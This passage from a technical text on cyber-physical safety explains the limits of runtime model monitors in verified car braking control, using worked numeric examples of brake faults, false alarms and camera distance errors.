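A model monitor reports a deviation only after it has happened. Suppose the model assumes the brakes can slow the car at 6 m/s², but they achieve only 4 m/s². At 20 m/s, φ allows the car to delay braking until it is 33.3 m from an obstacle, when full braking is the only verified action left. After 0.1 s of braking, the speed is 19.6 m/s instead of the predicted 19.4 m/s, and the monitor raises an alarm. The car is now 31.4 m from the obstacle and needs 48.0 m to stop. It hits the obstacle two seconds later at 11.5 m/s (42 km/h).

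The alarm is early enough only if the backup policy can still keep the system safe under the actual conditions. If the brakes deliver 4 m/s², the gap must be at least 50 m when braking begins at 20 m/s. The designer could instead define φ using 4 m/s² at all times, which would make the monitor unnecessary for this fault but require 17 m of extra distance before every acceleration.

Testing the brakes early, while the gap is still 60 m, leaves the car enough room to keep braking after an alarm and stop in time, even if noisy sensors make the test take a second or more. If the brakes pass, φ can use a deceleration of 6 m/s² for the rest of the approach, provided the road is no more slippery at the obstacle than where the brakes were tested.

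A sensitive monitor also raises false alarms. If the model's bounds hold for 99 per cent of steps, the car will have about 360 alarms an hour, and braking fully at each one would make the car useless and perhaps dangerous to the cars behind. Wider bounds reduce alarms, but φ must then use them too, or the monitor will miss deviations that the safety proof does not cover.

The monitor can miss perception faults because it uses the same estimates as φ. Suppose a camera places every obstacle 4 m too far away. As the car approaches, the measured gap shrinks by exactly the distance travelled, so every step agrees with the model. The monitor raises no alarm before the car hits the obstacle. Detecting this error takes a second sensor with different weaknesses, such as a radar.

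The backup policy may also depend on the faulty sensor. A car can finish braking in a straight line without its camera, but to swerve into the next lane it has to use the camera to find the lane. If the camera suddenly goes dark, the car can brake to a halt by following its last verified plan, which it made from good measurements. If the camera's error grows slowly, that plan may already be based on a wrong distance by the time anyone notices.
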